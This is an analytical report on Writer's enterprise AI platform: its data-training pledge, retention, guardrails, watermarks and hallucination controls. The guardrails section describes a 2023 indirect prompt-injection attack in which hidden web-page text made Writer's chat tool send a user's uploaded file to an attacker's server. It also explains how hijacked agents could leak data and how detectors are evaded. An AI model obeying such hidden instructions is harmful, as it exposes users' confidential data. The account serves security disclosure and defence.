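# Writer's responsible AI claims: customer data, guardrails and hallucination controls

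## Writer and its promise not to train on customer data

Writer is a San Francisco company that sells large organisations a platform for building and running AI agents. May Habib, now its chief executive, and Waseem Alshikh founded it in 2020. Its first product was a writing assistant. According to Contrary Research, the founders left their bigger plans for AI writing out of early pitches because they feared scaring clients off, and instead sold brand consistency and saved editing time. Companies now use the platform to build agents that work from the companies' own data. The World Economic Forum lists the agents' uses as product development, financial analysis and clinical research. Workday Ventures, an investor in Writer, names customers including Accenture, Intuit, L'Oréal, Salesforce, Uber and Vanguard in its company profile, *Writer*.

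A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, by running it over large amounts of text. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, call other programs and carry out a task in several steps. A model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false or that its sources do not support.

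Writer (2025) says it owns, designs and builds the Palmyra family of language models. Palmyra X5 dates from April 2025 and X6, the current default, from August 2026.

Writer tells buyers in regulated industries that it does not train on their data, that they can set guardrails (checks outside the model that can block inputs or outputs), that its tools help them catch hallucinations, and that it holds recognised security certifications. The data claim comes first here because customers have to hand over documents before the other claims matter.

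### The wording of the pledge

Writer makes the promise in several documents, and which ones apply depends on the customer. The terms of service cover free, trial and ordinary paid accounts, while the *Platform services agreement* covers enterprise customers. Writer spelled out that split in June 2026, according to *Writer Terms of Service* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The privacy policy covers individuals, such as someone who signs up with a personal email address, but not business accounts, according to Writer's *Privacy Policy update April 2026* (2026). Writer's *Data processing agreement*, or DPA, is part of the customer's main contract and covers only personal data. The last is the Trust page, where Writer describes its security and privacy practices to prospective buyers.

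The wording below from the terms of service and privacy policy comes from archived copies quoted in ConductAtlas's *No Model Training on User Materials* and *No Model Training on User Data* (2026).

| Document | Writer's words on training | Are outputs covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust page | "does not train its models on your data" | Yes, by name |
| Terms of service | "We will not use your Materials to train our models" | Yes: Materials means input and output |
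| Privacy policy | "in no event will we use any data you provide to us" for training | Yes, by name |
| DPA | None; it limits the purposes for which Writer may use personal data | Only personal data in them |
| Platform Services Agreement | "Writer will not use any Customer Materials to train its models" | Not by name |

None of these wordings has an exception for customers who give permission. However, people who search for the policy may find two conflicting versions published by ConductAtlas. *No AI Training on Customer Data Without Permission* quotes a ban that customers can waive, and *Data Use for Service Improvement and AI Training* quotes a sentence that allows training outright. Both are probably wrong, because Writer's own April 2026 notice has no exception for permission and lists the pledge as unchanged. ConductAtlas has since withheld some of the policy clauses it had published,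 and it now summarises the ban as absolute.

The main weakness is in the enterprise contract, the last row of the table and the one that matters most to a large company. The contract defines Customer Materials as whatever the customer and its users submit to the platform, and Output as what the platform generates in response. Its no-training sentence mentions only Customer Materials. Writer's Trust page does promise not to train on outputs, but the contract has a standard clause making it the complete agreement between the parties, in place of any other communication. An enterprise customer would therefore have trouble enforcing the Trust page's promise about outputs.

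Other clauses close much of this gap. The customer owns the output. If an answer repeats a passage from a confidential document, Writer's duty of confidentiality presumably still applies to it. If an answer contains someone's name or address, the DPA bars Writer from using those details for any purpose outside the two agreements. The gap remains for text the model composed itself.

That remainder matters slightly more because of a separate clause on what Writer calls Platform Metadata. Writer may aggregate "and/or" de-identify this data and then use it for any purpose, including to improve the platform. The definition covers any data derived from the customer's use of the platform, except Customer Materials. Its examples are usage figures, trends and performance statistics, so metadata most naturally means information about how people use the product, but read literally, the definition could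 also cover outputs. The clause in the terms of service, which ConductAtlas' *Metadata Aggregation and Use* reproduces, is even looser. It allows Writer to develop other products with the data, and the definition quoted there does not expressly exclude customers' material.

Writer has said repeatedly in public that it does not train on outputs, and nothing here suggests otherwise. The omission of outputs from the ban looks like a drafting gap, and it is easy to fix. The order form prevails over the main contract where the two conflict, so a customer can add a sentence to the order form extending the ban to outputs and anything derived from them.

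### Not training is different from not storing

A provider can keep a promise not to train on customer data and still hold years of a customer's files. People often confuse that promise with a promise not to store data. Training a model on a document changes the model's weights. No one can cleanly remove that influence later, and fragments of the text may appear in answers to other people. Storing a document puts a copy on a server. The owner can have the copy deleted, but until then a hacker might steal it, an employee might open it, or a court might order the company to produce it.

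On its Trust page, Writer claims a "zero data retention approach" but adds in the same sentence that it stores data for as long as the customer needs it to build with the platform. The data listed just above includes documents, style guides, uploaded media, tuning data, prompts and responses. This is ordinary retention limited by purpose, though most readers would take the claim to mean that Writer keeps nothing once it has returned an answer. At least one customer seems to have read it that way. In a testimonial on the page, the founder of Omnea Ventures praises Writer's policy of "not retaining or training on our data". Writer also blurs retention and training in its listing in the app directory of Slack, the workplace chat service. Under the heading for retention settings, Writer answers that it stores no customer data *in its models* and does not train on any, but it does not say how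 long the platform keeps a prompt.

A customer's administrator can set an automatic deletion schedule for the whole organisation. For a company worried about leaks, that setting probably protects more than Writer's promise not to train on customer data.

### One contract's path through the platform

Suppose a purchasing team uploads a confidential supply contract and asks an agent when the supplier may raise its prices.

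A file that a customer uploads becomes Customer Materials. Writer encrypts it in transit and in storage, and keeps it logically separate from other customers' files. Other teams in the customer's company cannot access it. Under the enterprise contract, Writer may host, back up, transmit and process the file only to provide and support the platform. Writer's staff can access user data only when their job requires it and the security team approves.

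The file may be stored on machines that Writer does not own. Writer's *Subprocessors* (2026), dated 20 April, lists 17 outside companies that handle personal data on behalf of Writer's customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply cloud services, Snowflake supplies a data warehouse, and firms such as Fullstory and Segment supply analytics. Writer accepts full liability for how these companies meet their data protection obligations.

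When the question comes in, the platform searches the stored documents for relevant passages and copies them into the prompt with the question, a step called retrieval. Palmyra then produces an answer. This doesn't change its weights, so the model itself keeps nothing of the contract. However, the platform does keep prompts and responses, which are on Writer's list of stored data. The pricing clause may therefore exist in both the original file and the chat history, and a customer setting a deletion schedule should check that it covers both. If the agent also looks the supplier up on the web, the query presumably goes to Tavily, which is on the list as the web search provider.

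Writer is required to delete a former customer's materials only if the customer asks in writing. For up to 30 days after the subscription ends, Writer will let the customer export its materials on written request. After that, Writer is "entitled to delete" them but doesn't have to. If the customer requests their destruction in writing, Writer must destroy them within 90 days of receiving the request.

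### When the model belongs to someone else

All of this assumes that Palmyra handles the request. An IT administrator can also switch on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, restrict them to certain teams, or make one of them the default. Writer (2026) says in its help guide that these models are off until an administrator enables them, except for image generation. Writer has no image generator of its own, so image requests go to a third-party model from the start, currently GPT 5.4 Image2. Ticking the box labelled "Always enable new models" turns on every model a provider adds later, for all teams, so a cautious administrator would leave it unticked.

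Writer promises not to train its own models on customer data, but this promise does not cover outside models such as Claude or GPT. The enterprise contract also addresses third-party services that a customer chooses to connect to or use. If the customer authorises its materials to pass through such a service, the service's terms apply, and Writer accepts no responsibility for what the provider does with the materials.

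How far that clause reaches depends on which of Writer's two routes the customer uses. In the first, the customer brings its own account with AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, or with OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. Requests use the customer's credentials, the provider bills the customer directly, and Writer adds a 10% fee. The legal position is fairly clear, since the clause expressly includes technology that the customer introduces to the platform. The customer's contract with Amazon or OpenRouter and any terms the model's developer attaches govern what happens to the data.

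The second route is less clear. Writer offers a catalogue of third-party models that it says it hosts and manages itself, and it bills customers for their usage. Writer could run a model whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek's, on servers it rents, without the developer seeing any prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their leading models, so either the lab or one of its cloud partners has to run them. Neither lab is on Writer's April list of subprocessors, though Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenRouter are. Writer may reach the labs' models through those companies, or the list, which is six months older than the help guide, may predate the arrangement.

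On one reading, the company running the model is Writer's subprocessor, and Writer is responsible for its handling of personal data. On the other, that company provides a third-party service that the customer chose to switch on, and Writer has no responsibility for it. The difference probably matters less for training than for storage and liability, because Anthropic also promises not to train on its commercial customers' content, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains the same clause. But the purchasing team's contract would still pass through another company's systems and stay there for as long as that company keeps it. It is worth getting Writer to state in writing who runs each model and under whose terms.

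### What went into Palmyra X5

Writer trained Palmyra X5 on other people's documents, even if it didn't use its customers'. It described the training data in its answers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic index that scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* contains these answers, which cover X5 but not its successor.

Writer says there that it used publicly available data from the internet, data licensed from third parties, and synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model. The main training run used 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The data also included 80 billion tokens for fine-tuning and 15 million scanned documents. Writer's listed sources include "enterprise data partnerships" that supplied financial reports, legal filings and healthcare records. Writer instructed medical contributors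 to label records with the right codes, put physicians' notes into plain language and check pairings of drugs and diagnoses.

Writer says that it removed health information and other identifying details before training, using a mix of fixed rules and models that recognise names. Human reviewers then checked the scripts for precision and recall. Recall, the share of real identifiers that the scripts caught, is the important figure for patients, but Writer does not give it. Scripts with 99.9% recall would still leave 1,000 identifiers in a collection that started with a million. Removing names also does not always make a record anonymous, because a rare diagnosis, a date and a town can together be enough to identify someone.

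Writer also does not name the companies that licensed the data to it, or its largest public sources, so patients cannot learn from these answers whether their records were included. None of this breaks the pledge, which covers the records a hospital uploads as a Writer customer. A patient whose record reached Writer through another organisation's licence can rely only on the de-identification scripts.

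### What a customer can check

Stanford CRFM gave Writer credit for using no customer data in training, but it relied on Writer's own statement. In the same answers, Writer says no third party has access to the training data, citing confidentiality, security and the proprietary nature of its models.

A customer can check many of the practices related to Writer's promise. It can see which models are enabled, set the deletion schedule and read the audit logs. It can also ask for Writer's SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's account of its security controls. If it subscribes to updates of the subprocessor list, it has 14 days to object to a new subprocessor. Under the DPA, it can ask once a year for records showing how Writer handles personal data. If those records and Writer's written answers fall short, it can ask to inspect Writer's premises and systems. It must give 21 days' notice, agree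 on the scope with Writer and pay for Writer's time.

None of these rights lets a customer inspect a training set. A customer could plant a unique nonsense phrase in its documents and try to get a later Palmyra model to produce it. If the model did, that would be strong evidence that Writer had trained on the documents, but a failure to produce the phrase would prove very little, since models reproduce only a small part of their training text word for word.

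The customer is therefore relying on a contract for Writer's promise not to train on its data, and the contract's remedies are limited. In most cases, neither side can claim lost profits, and total liability is capped at twelve months' fees. The exceptions to these two limits include fraud, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and misappropriation of intellectual property, but not breach of confidentiality. A claim would probably be exempt from both limits if Writer deliberately trained on a client's contracts, but probably not if an engineer accidentally pointed a training job at the wrong storage folder.

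## How the guardrails work and what they cover

Writer's no-training pledge covers data the company already holds. Guardrails can keep some of that data from reaching a model.

Writer used to apply the word "guardrails" more broadly. In *AI guardrails*, Wei (2024) included checks on brand style and inclusive language, as well as highlights on claims that need fact-checking. The current guardrails feature is narrower and dates from 2 December 2025. It comes only with the Enterprise plan, and a customer's administrators configure it in Control Center, formerly AI Studio.

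### A request from start to finish

When an employee types a question to an agent, the request passes through Writer's gateway, where guardrails can check text at three points, according to Writer's developer guide.

A pre-call check scans what the employee typed before it reaches the model. If the check finds forbidden content, the platform returns an error without sending the text to the model, so the customer doesn't pay for a model call. This adds a delay, because the model can't start until the check has finished.

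A during-call check scans the same text while the model is working on it. The platform holds the answer until both have finished, so the employee waits only as long as the slower of the two takes. If a check takes half a second and the model takes four seconds, the employee waits four and a half seconds with a pre-call check and four with a during-call check. However, the model has already received the text by the time a during-call check blocks it. This hardly matters for an abusive prompt, but sensitive data, such as a patient's record that must be kept from another company's model, needs a pre-call check.

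A post-call check scans only the model's answer. Customers need it because a model can invent a plausible ID number, or repeat a real one, even when the question was harmless. Writer's help page *Guardrails* uses the example of a model giving out the chief executive's phone number, which the check then blocks or removes. The check adds to the total response time.

The delays are different when the platform streams an answer, showing the words as the model produces them. A pre-call check only makes the stream start later. A during-call check delays it only if the check is still running when the first words are ready. With a post-call check, the platform must collect and check the whole answer before releasing it, so if a reply takes 20 seconds to write, the user sees nothing for more than 20 seconds. When streaming speed matters, Writer advises customers to prefer a during-call check on the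 input when possible. That is reasonable for a shopping assistant but poor advice for a hospital, since a check on the question can't catch a problem that first appears in the answer.

### Who does the detecting

Only one of Writer's four guardrails, data loss prevention (DLP), is its own. For the other three, Writer sends the text to Amazon or Microsoft and acts on the result.

| Guardrail | Who detects | What it looks for | When it runs |
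|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in DLP | Writer | Personal and financial data, government IDs, healthcare identifiers, passwords and other secrets | Before the call |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon | Harmful content, attempts to manipulate the model, personal data, topics and words the customer bans | Before, during or after |
| Azure Text Moderation | Microsoft | Hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence | Before or after |
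| Azure Prompt Shields | Microsoft | Attempts to manipulate the model, in prompts or documents | Before or during |

The DLP guardrail is recent. Writer's *Configure guardrails*, the June 2026 version of the developer guide, lists only guardrails from Amazon and Microsoft, so at that point Writer was connecting customers to detection tools made by other companies. Writer also says on its Trust page that it has built its own classifier, which scores inputs and outputs for toxicity, including insults and threats. The developer guide does not explain how to set up this classifier, but Writer offers documentation for it on request.

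With Bedrock, the customer must create a guardrail in its own Amazon account, decide what to block, and give Writer the credentials to use it. A bank might block discussion of its competitors, for example. According to Writer's *Set up Bedrock guardrails*, the platform then calls one specific version of the guardrail. If the bank tightens its rules and publishes version 4, the platform will keep using version 3 until an administrator changes the setting. Bedrock can also check whether an answer matches its sources.

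Azure Text Moderation scores each category of harm from 0 to 6 and blocks anything that reaches a threshold. Writer's *Set up Azure Content Safety guardrails* gives a default threshold of 2, which is towards the strict end. A legal team that summarises assault cases may have to raise the threshold to keep its ordinary work from being blocked.

Amazon and Microsoft must receive the text to check it, so the order of the checks matters. If Bedrock runs first, Amazon receives any card number in the text before a guardrail can block it. Administrators give each guardrail a priority number, and the lowest number runs first. Writer recommends giving DLP the lowest number if it must inspect data before an outside provider does. Once DLP blocks a request, the later guardrails don't run.

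A customer that relies on DLP alone has two gaps. First, DLP runs before the call, so it doesn't check answers. Text Moderation does check answers, but only for harmful content, so a customer who wants to catch personal data in them apparently needs Bedrock. Second, Writer says that pre-call checks read "user input only", which, taken literally, excludes the passages that retrieval adds to the prompt from stored documents. A government ID number in a stored file could then reach the model without DLP checking it. A customer can test this by putting a made-up ID number in a file and asking the agent about it.

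### Teams and switched-off guardrails

A new guardrail applies to every team in the organisation unless an administrator limits it to certain teams. If so, it does not apply to requests from people on other teams. Writer suggests that a healthcare team might need strict blocking of personal data, while an internal tools team might need no guardrails.

Whether a guardrail applies depends on who the user is, not on what the request is about. If a hospital applies its strictest guardrail only to clinical staff, someone in marketing can paste in a patient's story for a newsletter and no guardrail will check it. It's safer to apply DLP to everyone and limit a rule to certain teams only when it would get in the way of others' work, as a ban on violent content would for the legal team above.

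An administrator can delete a guardrail or disable it temporarily, which keeps its settings. Either way, the agents keep running without the check. Employees would probably not notice, because the only visible sign of a guardrail is the error shown when it blocks something. A company that depends on a guardrail should therefore test it regularly with a message it ought to block.

Writer is less clear about what happens when an outside provider fails to respond. Its Bedrock guide lists exceeding Amazon's rate limit as a common error and suggests retrying or asking for a higher quota, but it doesn't explain whether the platform blocks the unchecked request or lets it through. A regulated company should find out before going live.

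### What gets through

If an employee types "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456", an example from Writer's help page, a pre-call check finds the number and the platform stops the request. The agent receives an error that includes the guardrail's name and the violation type, `CREDIT_CARD`, and can then ask the employee to remove the number and try again.

This number is a poor choice for a customer testing its own guardrail, though, because its last digit is wrong. The last digit of a real card number is calculated from the others to catch typing errors. A detector that checks this calculation would let the number through, and the customer might wrongly conclude that the guardrail was broken. Payment companies publish test numbers that pass the check.

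Conversations are harder to check because guardrails in no-code chat apps, which customers build without programming, evaluate only the last message. For example, a finance employee might tell such an app that she has seen Acme's unpublished results and they are poor, then ask, "Should I sell before Thursday?" Each message is normal on its own, but together they amount to a request for advice on insider trading. A guardrail banning that topic checks only the second message and would not flag it. The model, which presumably has the whole conversation, would then answer. A post-call check might still catch the answer if it mentions both the results and the sale, but "Yes, that would be sensible" would pass.

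The most serious limit, according to the developer guide, is that guardrails used with three of Writer's tools apply "for now" only to other companies' models, not to Writer's own. The tools are the API, through which a customer's software calls Writer's models; the SDKs, which are code libraries for doing so; and Agent Builder, a low-code tool for making agents. The limit was in the guide's June 2026 version and was still there in December. However, the April 2026 version of the help page says that Bedrock guardrails cover Writer's Palmyra models, custom agents and the API. In its introduction to Control Center, Writer also tells customers that controls they configure once apply to every agent and application built on Writer.

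The developer guide is probably right, because it is newer and a company is unlikely to publish an exception to its own safety feature by mistake and leave it up for six months. The help page is also unreliable on other points. It names Bedrock as the only provider, which is out of date, and it says both that guardrails apply to the whole organisation and that administrators can limit them to certain teams. If the developer guide is right, the guardrails a company has configured don't protect applications it builds on Palmyra through the API. The exception doesn't mention no-code agents or Writer's ready-made assistant, so guardrails presumably do cover Palmyra there. A customer can check this in a few minutes by sending a test card number to Palmyra through the API and seeing whether the error comes back.

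None of Writer's guides to these guardrails gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's staff send 50,000 messages a day. If a guardrail wrongly blocks one in 200, it interrupts work 250 times a day, and administrators will be tempted to switch it off. If 1,000 of the messages contain personal data and the guardrail catches 98% of those, 20 still reach the model. A customer can measure its own rates. According to the help page, a guardrail can log violations without blocking them, so a company could run one in that mode for a few weeks and have someone check the log for false alarms. To estimate misses, someone would also have to read a sample of the messages that the guardrail passed.

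### Hostile instructions hidden in content

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that a model will read, such as a web page or an emailed document. The model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text it was only supposed to summarise, so it may follow the hidden instructions.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) reported a successful attack of this kind on Writer. The security company and the researcher Kai Greshake put instructions on a web page in text invisible to human visitors. When a user asked Writer's chat tool to draw on that page, the tool sent the contents of the user's uploaded file, which held invented salaries and social security numbers, to a server the researchers controlled. The user hadn't asked for this and had no obvious sign that it had happened.

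PromptArmor told Writer about the problem on 29 November 2023. On 5 December, Writer replied that it did not consider this a security issue, because real customer accounts could not access websites. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same flaw, heard nothing more, and published on 15 December. Writer closed the route within days of publication. Willison (2023), a software developer, called the reply "a huge failure" in *Data exfiltration from Writer.com with indirect prompt injection*. That seems fair, since PromptArmor had supplied video of the attack. The quick repair suggests that Writer delayed because it misjudged the report, not because the flaw was hard to fix.

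Writer's Trust page now says that the platform doesn't display images or clickable links in its output and can't contact any web address that appears there. These restrictions protect against the data theft that PromptArmor demonstrated by removing one way to send the stolen data out, but they don't stop a model from following hidden instructions.

Writer's agents have since gained other ways to send data. In November 2025, Writer launched an agent that can browse the web and act in connected systems such as Slack, Salesforce and Google Workspace. An agent that follows a hidden instruction could post a confidential figure in the wrong Slack channel without displaying a link. Writer checks identity and permissions before an agent acts in a connected system, but a hijacked agent would be using a real employee's permissions.

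Administrators can reduce this risk with settings released with the agent. They can restrict browsing to approved domains, limit searches to a list of websites, and let a connector read from a system but not write to it. Prompt Shields and Bedrock's filter for manipulation attempts add further protection, and Prompt Shields checks documents as well as prompts. Attackers can often get past such detectors by rewording their instructions, so limits on what an agent can do are probably better protection. For example, an agent without permission to post can't leak what it has read by posting it.

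### Watermarks

Guardrails do not affect text once it leaves the platform. In a press release dated 27 October, Writer (2026) introduced invisible, customer-specific watermarks and presented them as a way for companies to control AI detection.

Text watermarking usually works by using a secret key to slightly bias a model's choice among several suitable words. The bias is too small for a reader to notice, but software with the key can detect it by examining enough words. Anthropic announced a watermark of this kind in August for future Claude models, according to Bergmann's *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (2026). iA's *Nothing to Hide* (2026), an essay by a maker of writing software, adds that OpenAI followed and that editing a passage distorts its watermark. This is a weakness for a company like Writer, whose customers often edit drafts before publishing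 them.

AI labs tightly control their watermarking keys and detectors (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*; Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). Writer's version appears to give that control to the customer. A mark specific to each customer implies a separate key for each, so a bank could check whether a leaked memo came from its own agents, but a journalist with the same memo could not. If the marks work through word choice, they probably cover only text from Writer's Palmyra models, since the company running a model controls how it picks words. Text that a customer generates with Claude through Writer's platform may carry Anthropic's mark instead.

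Writer used to offer a more general tool for checking whether AI had written a text. Writer removed the tool from its SDKs in June 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

The legal background to all these watermarks is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can detect it as AI-generated. A mark that only the customer can detect does little for the people who receive the text. Ball argues that hidden marks in general have the same problem, because a provider can technically comply with the article while readers learn nothing.

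It is also unclear whether Writer introduced its watermarks in time. According to Ball, systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while anything launched later had to comply from its first day. Writer released Palmyra X6 on 6 August. If X6 counts as a new system and was available in the EU from the start, Writer had to mark its text from launch, and the October watermarks came nearly 12 weeks late unless Writer was already using another method. If X6 counts as an upgrade to a platform already on sale there, the December deadline applied, and Writer announced its watermarks five weeks before it.

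## Claim detection and other controls on hallucination

Most of Writer's guardrails detect forbidden content, so they wouldn't catch a false statement such as a wrong sales figure. To deal with false statements, Writer first gives the model the right documents to answer from. An optional Amazon check can then compare the answer with those documents, and an editor feature called claim detection flags statements for a person to check.

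### How Knowledge Graph finds a passage

Knowledge Graph is Writer's retrieval system. A customer uploads files, connects a store such as Google Drive or SharePoint, or adds websites. According to Writer's *Connect your data to AI with Knowledge Graph*, the system then looks for entities, concepts and the relationships between them, and builds a searchable graph in which each data point is a node and each relationship is an edge between two nodes.

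The usual alternative is vector search, which turns every passage into a list of numbers and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works badly when a company has many near-identical documents. If the purchasing team has six yearly versions of one supply contract, all six price clauses will be about equally close to the question. A graph that records which contract replaced which can help, but only if the system detected that relationship when it indexed the files.

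When someone asks a question, the system first filters the stored passages. Writer's *Configure Knowledge Graph query parameters* describes two tests that each passage must pass, one for matching keywords and one for similar meaning, both with a default threshold of 0.7 out of 1. The system then ranks the remaining passages and sends the top ones to the model. By default, it gives keywords and meaning equal weight and sends up to 30 passages, although Writer recommends no more than 25. Developers can also have the system split a complicated question into smaller ones and answer each separately.

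Requiring both tests can exclude the right passage. Suppose an employee asks when the supplier can raise its prices, and the contract says "fees are subject to annual adjustment". The clause is close in meaning to the question but shares none of its important words, so it might fail the keyword test. The model would then have to answer without it. A developer who notices this can lower the keyword threshold.

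Another setting, the grounding level, controls how closely the answer must follow the passages. The strictest value is 0, and 1 gives the model the most freedom, so raising the level makes answers less reliable, despite the setting's name. In Writer's example, the source passage is about an API that supports JSON responses. At 0.5, the sample answer adds that this "suggests additional capabilities", and at 1 it adds that other formats might be possible. The source supports neither addition, so both are mild hallucinations. The default is 0, and a company that wants factual answers should leave it there.

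Even perfect grounding doesn't help with questions that need every relevant document. Writer's *How to use Knowledge Graph* warns that the system does badly at exhaustive answers, and advises against asking, for example, how much a client has spent in total. If the client has 200 invoices and the model receives 30, it can add those 30 correctly, cite every one, and still give the wrong total.

Writer claims on the same help page that Knowledge Graph retrieves data "more accurately than any other tools". The evidence for this is thin and old. In 2024, Writer compared retrieval systems on RobustQA, a question-answering benchmark covering several subjects. Its own system responded in under a second and got 86.31% of answers right, which leaves about one in seven wrong. *Graph-Based RAG for Dense Enterprise Knowledge* (Kim, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a talk in which Sam Julien of Writer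 gave that figure and reported that the system beat vector approaches by a wide margin. A 2024 comparison can't support a claim about every tool on sale in 2026, and a general benchmark probably doesn't reproduce the problem of six near-identical contracts.

The system Julien described also used Fusion-in-Decoder, according to AI Engineer's *When Vectors Break Down* (2025). In this technique, the model processes each passage separately alongside the question, then draws on all of them to write one answer. Writer's current developer guides don't make clear how much of that design remains.

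### What a citation proves

In WRITER Agent, the company's ready-made assistant, a user can click a citation to see the source excerpt for an answer. Since February 2026, Writer has also put citations in the documents the agent produces. The user can leave them out when downloading a document, so a colleague who receives the file may have no sources to check.

Developers who query Knowledge Graph through the API have to switch inline citations on. According to Writer's *Work with inline citations in Knowledge Graph responses*, each citation for a file then leads to the source passage, its page number and a score. A score of 0.95 means that the passage ranked highly in the search, not that there is a 95% chance that the sentence is true or that the passage supports it.

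A citation can also be slightly wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In one of Writer's examples, an answer about the fictional Acme Corp says that adoption of smart manufacturing has risen by 40% "across similar companies". The cited passage gives that figure for mid-size manufacturers, and nothing in the example shows that Acme is one. The answer's opening sentence, which lists Acme's three product categories, has no citation. A reader who sees two citations in a short paragraph could easily assume that they cover all of it.

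### Amazon's contextual grounding check

Customers who use Amazon's Bedrock guardrails can automate part of this checking. Writer describes Bedrock's contextual grounding policy as a check for hallucinations and relevance. The policy scores whether the source supports the answer and whether the answer addresses the question. Suppose a user asks how much notice a contract requires for a price rise, and the contract says 90 days. If the agent answers "30 days", the answer should fail on grounding. If it accurately quotes the payment terms, the answer is grounded but irrelevant.

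The customer sets the threshold in Amazon's console, not in Writer's Control Center. A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but also blocks some accurate paraphrases. The customer can also choose to return a modified response instead of the usual error. In a chat tool, a message such as "I couldn't find support for this in your documents" is probably more useful.

The check has to run after the model answers, and Amazon needs the retrieved passages as well as the answer. A customer should confirm that its setup sends both before relying on the check. If the exception in Writer's developer guide is accurate, the check doesn't cover applications that call Palmyra through the API.

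A grounded answer can also be false. If retrieval fetches last year's contract and the agent correctly reports its notice period, the answer will pass a grounding check even if the notice period has since changed.

### Claim detection

When a user clicks a shield-shaped button in Writer's document editor, claim detection highlights claims that may need fact-checking. Writer's *Claim detection* defines a claim as a statistic, a quote or an anecdote.

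Claim detection highlights statements without judging whether they are true, so an accurate statistic and an invented one get the same highlight. Writer says on the same page that its model has "no way to confirm that the statement is factual" and that a human editor should verify facts and statistics before publication. Writer also advises heavy users to check their work with claim detection because language models aren't trained to verify facts.

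According to the help page, the button highlights claims "that WRITER can't verify", which could mislead users into thinking that Writer has verified everything else, when it has not. "This medicine is safe during pregnancy" is not a statistic, a quote or an anecdote, so it falls outside Writer's definition of what the editor highlights, although an error there could do more harm than a wrong percentage. Claim detection also requires someone to open the text in the editor, so an agent that sends its answer straight to Slack or Salesforce bypasses it.

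The feature gives editors a useful list of claims to check, since invented quotes and statistics are common hallucinations and easy to skim past. But they still have to do all the checking themselves.

It is unclear whether Writer still offers claim detection. In March 2026, Writer's *Plans & pricing* listed it among the controls on agents' output, and an older help-centre list, *Generating content*, still included it in June. By 25 August, Writer's help-centre index had no article on it, though it still had articles on other editing features. Writer's release notes from February to August don't announce its removal. Writer has probably retired the feature or stopped promoting it, but a missing help article is weak evidence. A buyer who wants claim detection should ask to see it working in the current product.

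### The release thresholds for Palmyra X5

Besides these controls on individual answers and documents, Writer set limits on how poorly Palmyra X5 could perform in pre-release testing. It gave these limits in its answers to Stanford CRFM, after saying it had published no formal numeric thresholds when the model launched.

| Risk | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | More than 3% of test completions flagged | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a block |
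| Hallucination | F1 below 75 on question-answering benchmarks | Delay release and retrain |
| Bias | More than 15% skew in outputs across prompts about identity | Alignment tuning (further training to correct the behaviour) |
| Privacy | Any memorised personal data in public benchmarks | Block release and audit the training |

F1 is a score that combines precision and recall. In one common version for question answering, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference that appear in the model's answer. The formula is:

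F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

People often multiply the result by 100. Suppose the reference answer is "4.2 million dollars in 2025" and the model answers "4.8 million dollars in 2025". Four of the five words match in each direction, so precision and recall are both 0.8 and F1 is 80. The model got the only important word wrong and still scored above Writer's threshold. The correct answer "4.2 million" would score lower, at about 57, because its precision would be 1 but its recall only 0.4.

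Writer doesn't say how it computes F1 or which benchmarks it uses, so its version may avoid this problem. The threshold also applies to the score on a whole benchmark, not to individual answers. Two models that are very different to work with could both score 75, one by answering three-quarters of the questions perfectly and the rest completely wrongly, and the other by giving correct but wordy answers to all of them.

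The privacy threshold covers only personal data that turns up in public benchmarks, so it is less absolute than it sounds. Writer licensed healthcare records for training, and a public benchmark is unlikely to contain prompts that would draw out a particular patient's details. A model could therefore memorise part of a licensed record and still meet the threshold.

Writer disclosed the thresholds but not X5's risk results, so outsiders can't tell whether the model met them, or by how much. The company told Stanford CRFM that it would describe its risk evaluations, including accuracy, in a technical report available to customers under a non-disclosure agreement. A prospective customer should ask for that report and look for the F1 score.

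### FailSafeQA

Writer has been more open about an earlier model, Palmyra-Fin, which it built for finance. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues at Writer (2025) introduced a benchmark called FailSafeQA and used it to test 24 models.

The benchmark has 220 examples based on American companies' annual reports, most of them longer than 16,000 tokens. The researchers took a clear question about each report and made it harder in ways a real user might, by adding spelling mistakes, cutting it down to something like a search query, or rephrasing it without financial terms. For example, "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" became "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" In other cases, they kept the original question but damaged the report's text to imitate a bad scan. A good model should still answer in all of these cases.

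The researchers also tested two cases in which a good model should decline to answer. In one, they left the report out, as if an upload had failed. In the other, they supplied a report unrelated to the question. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded every response from 1 to 6, and a response passed if it scored at least 4.

Robustness is the share of examples in which a model passed the original question and all four altered versions. A single failure among the five counts against the model. Context grounding is the share of responses that passed when the report was missing or irrelevant. The results for Palmyra-Fin, OpenAI's o3-mini and an openly available model from Alibaba were:

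| Measure | Palmyra-Fin | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Robustness | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Irrelevant report | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Missing report | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Context grounding | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Combined score | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

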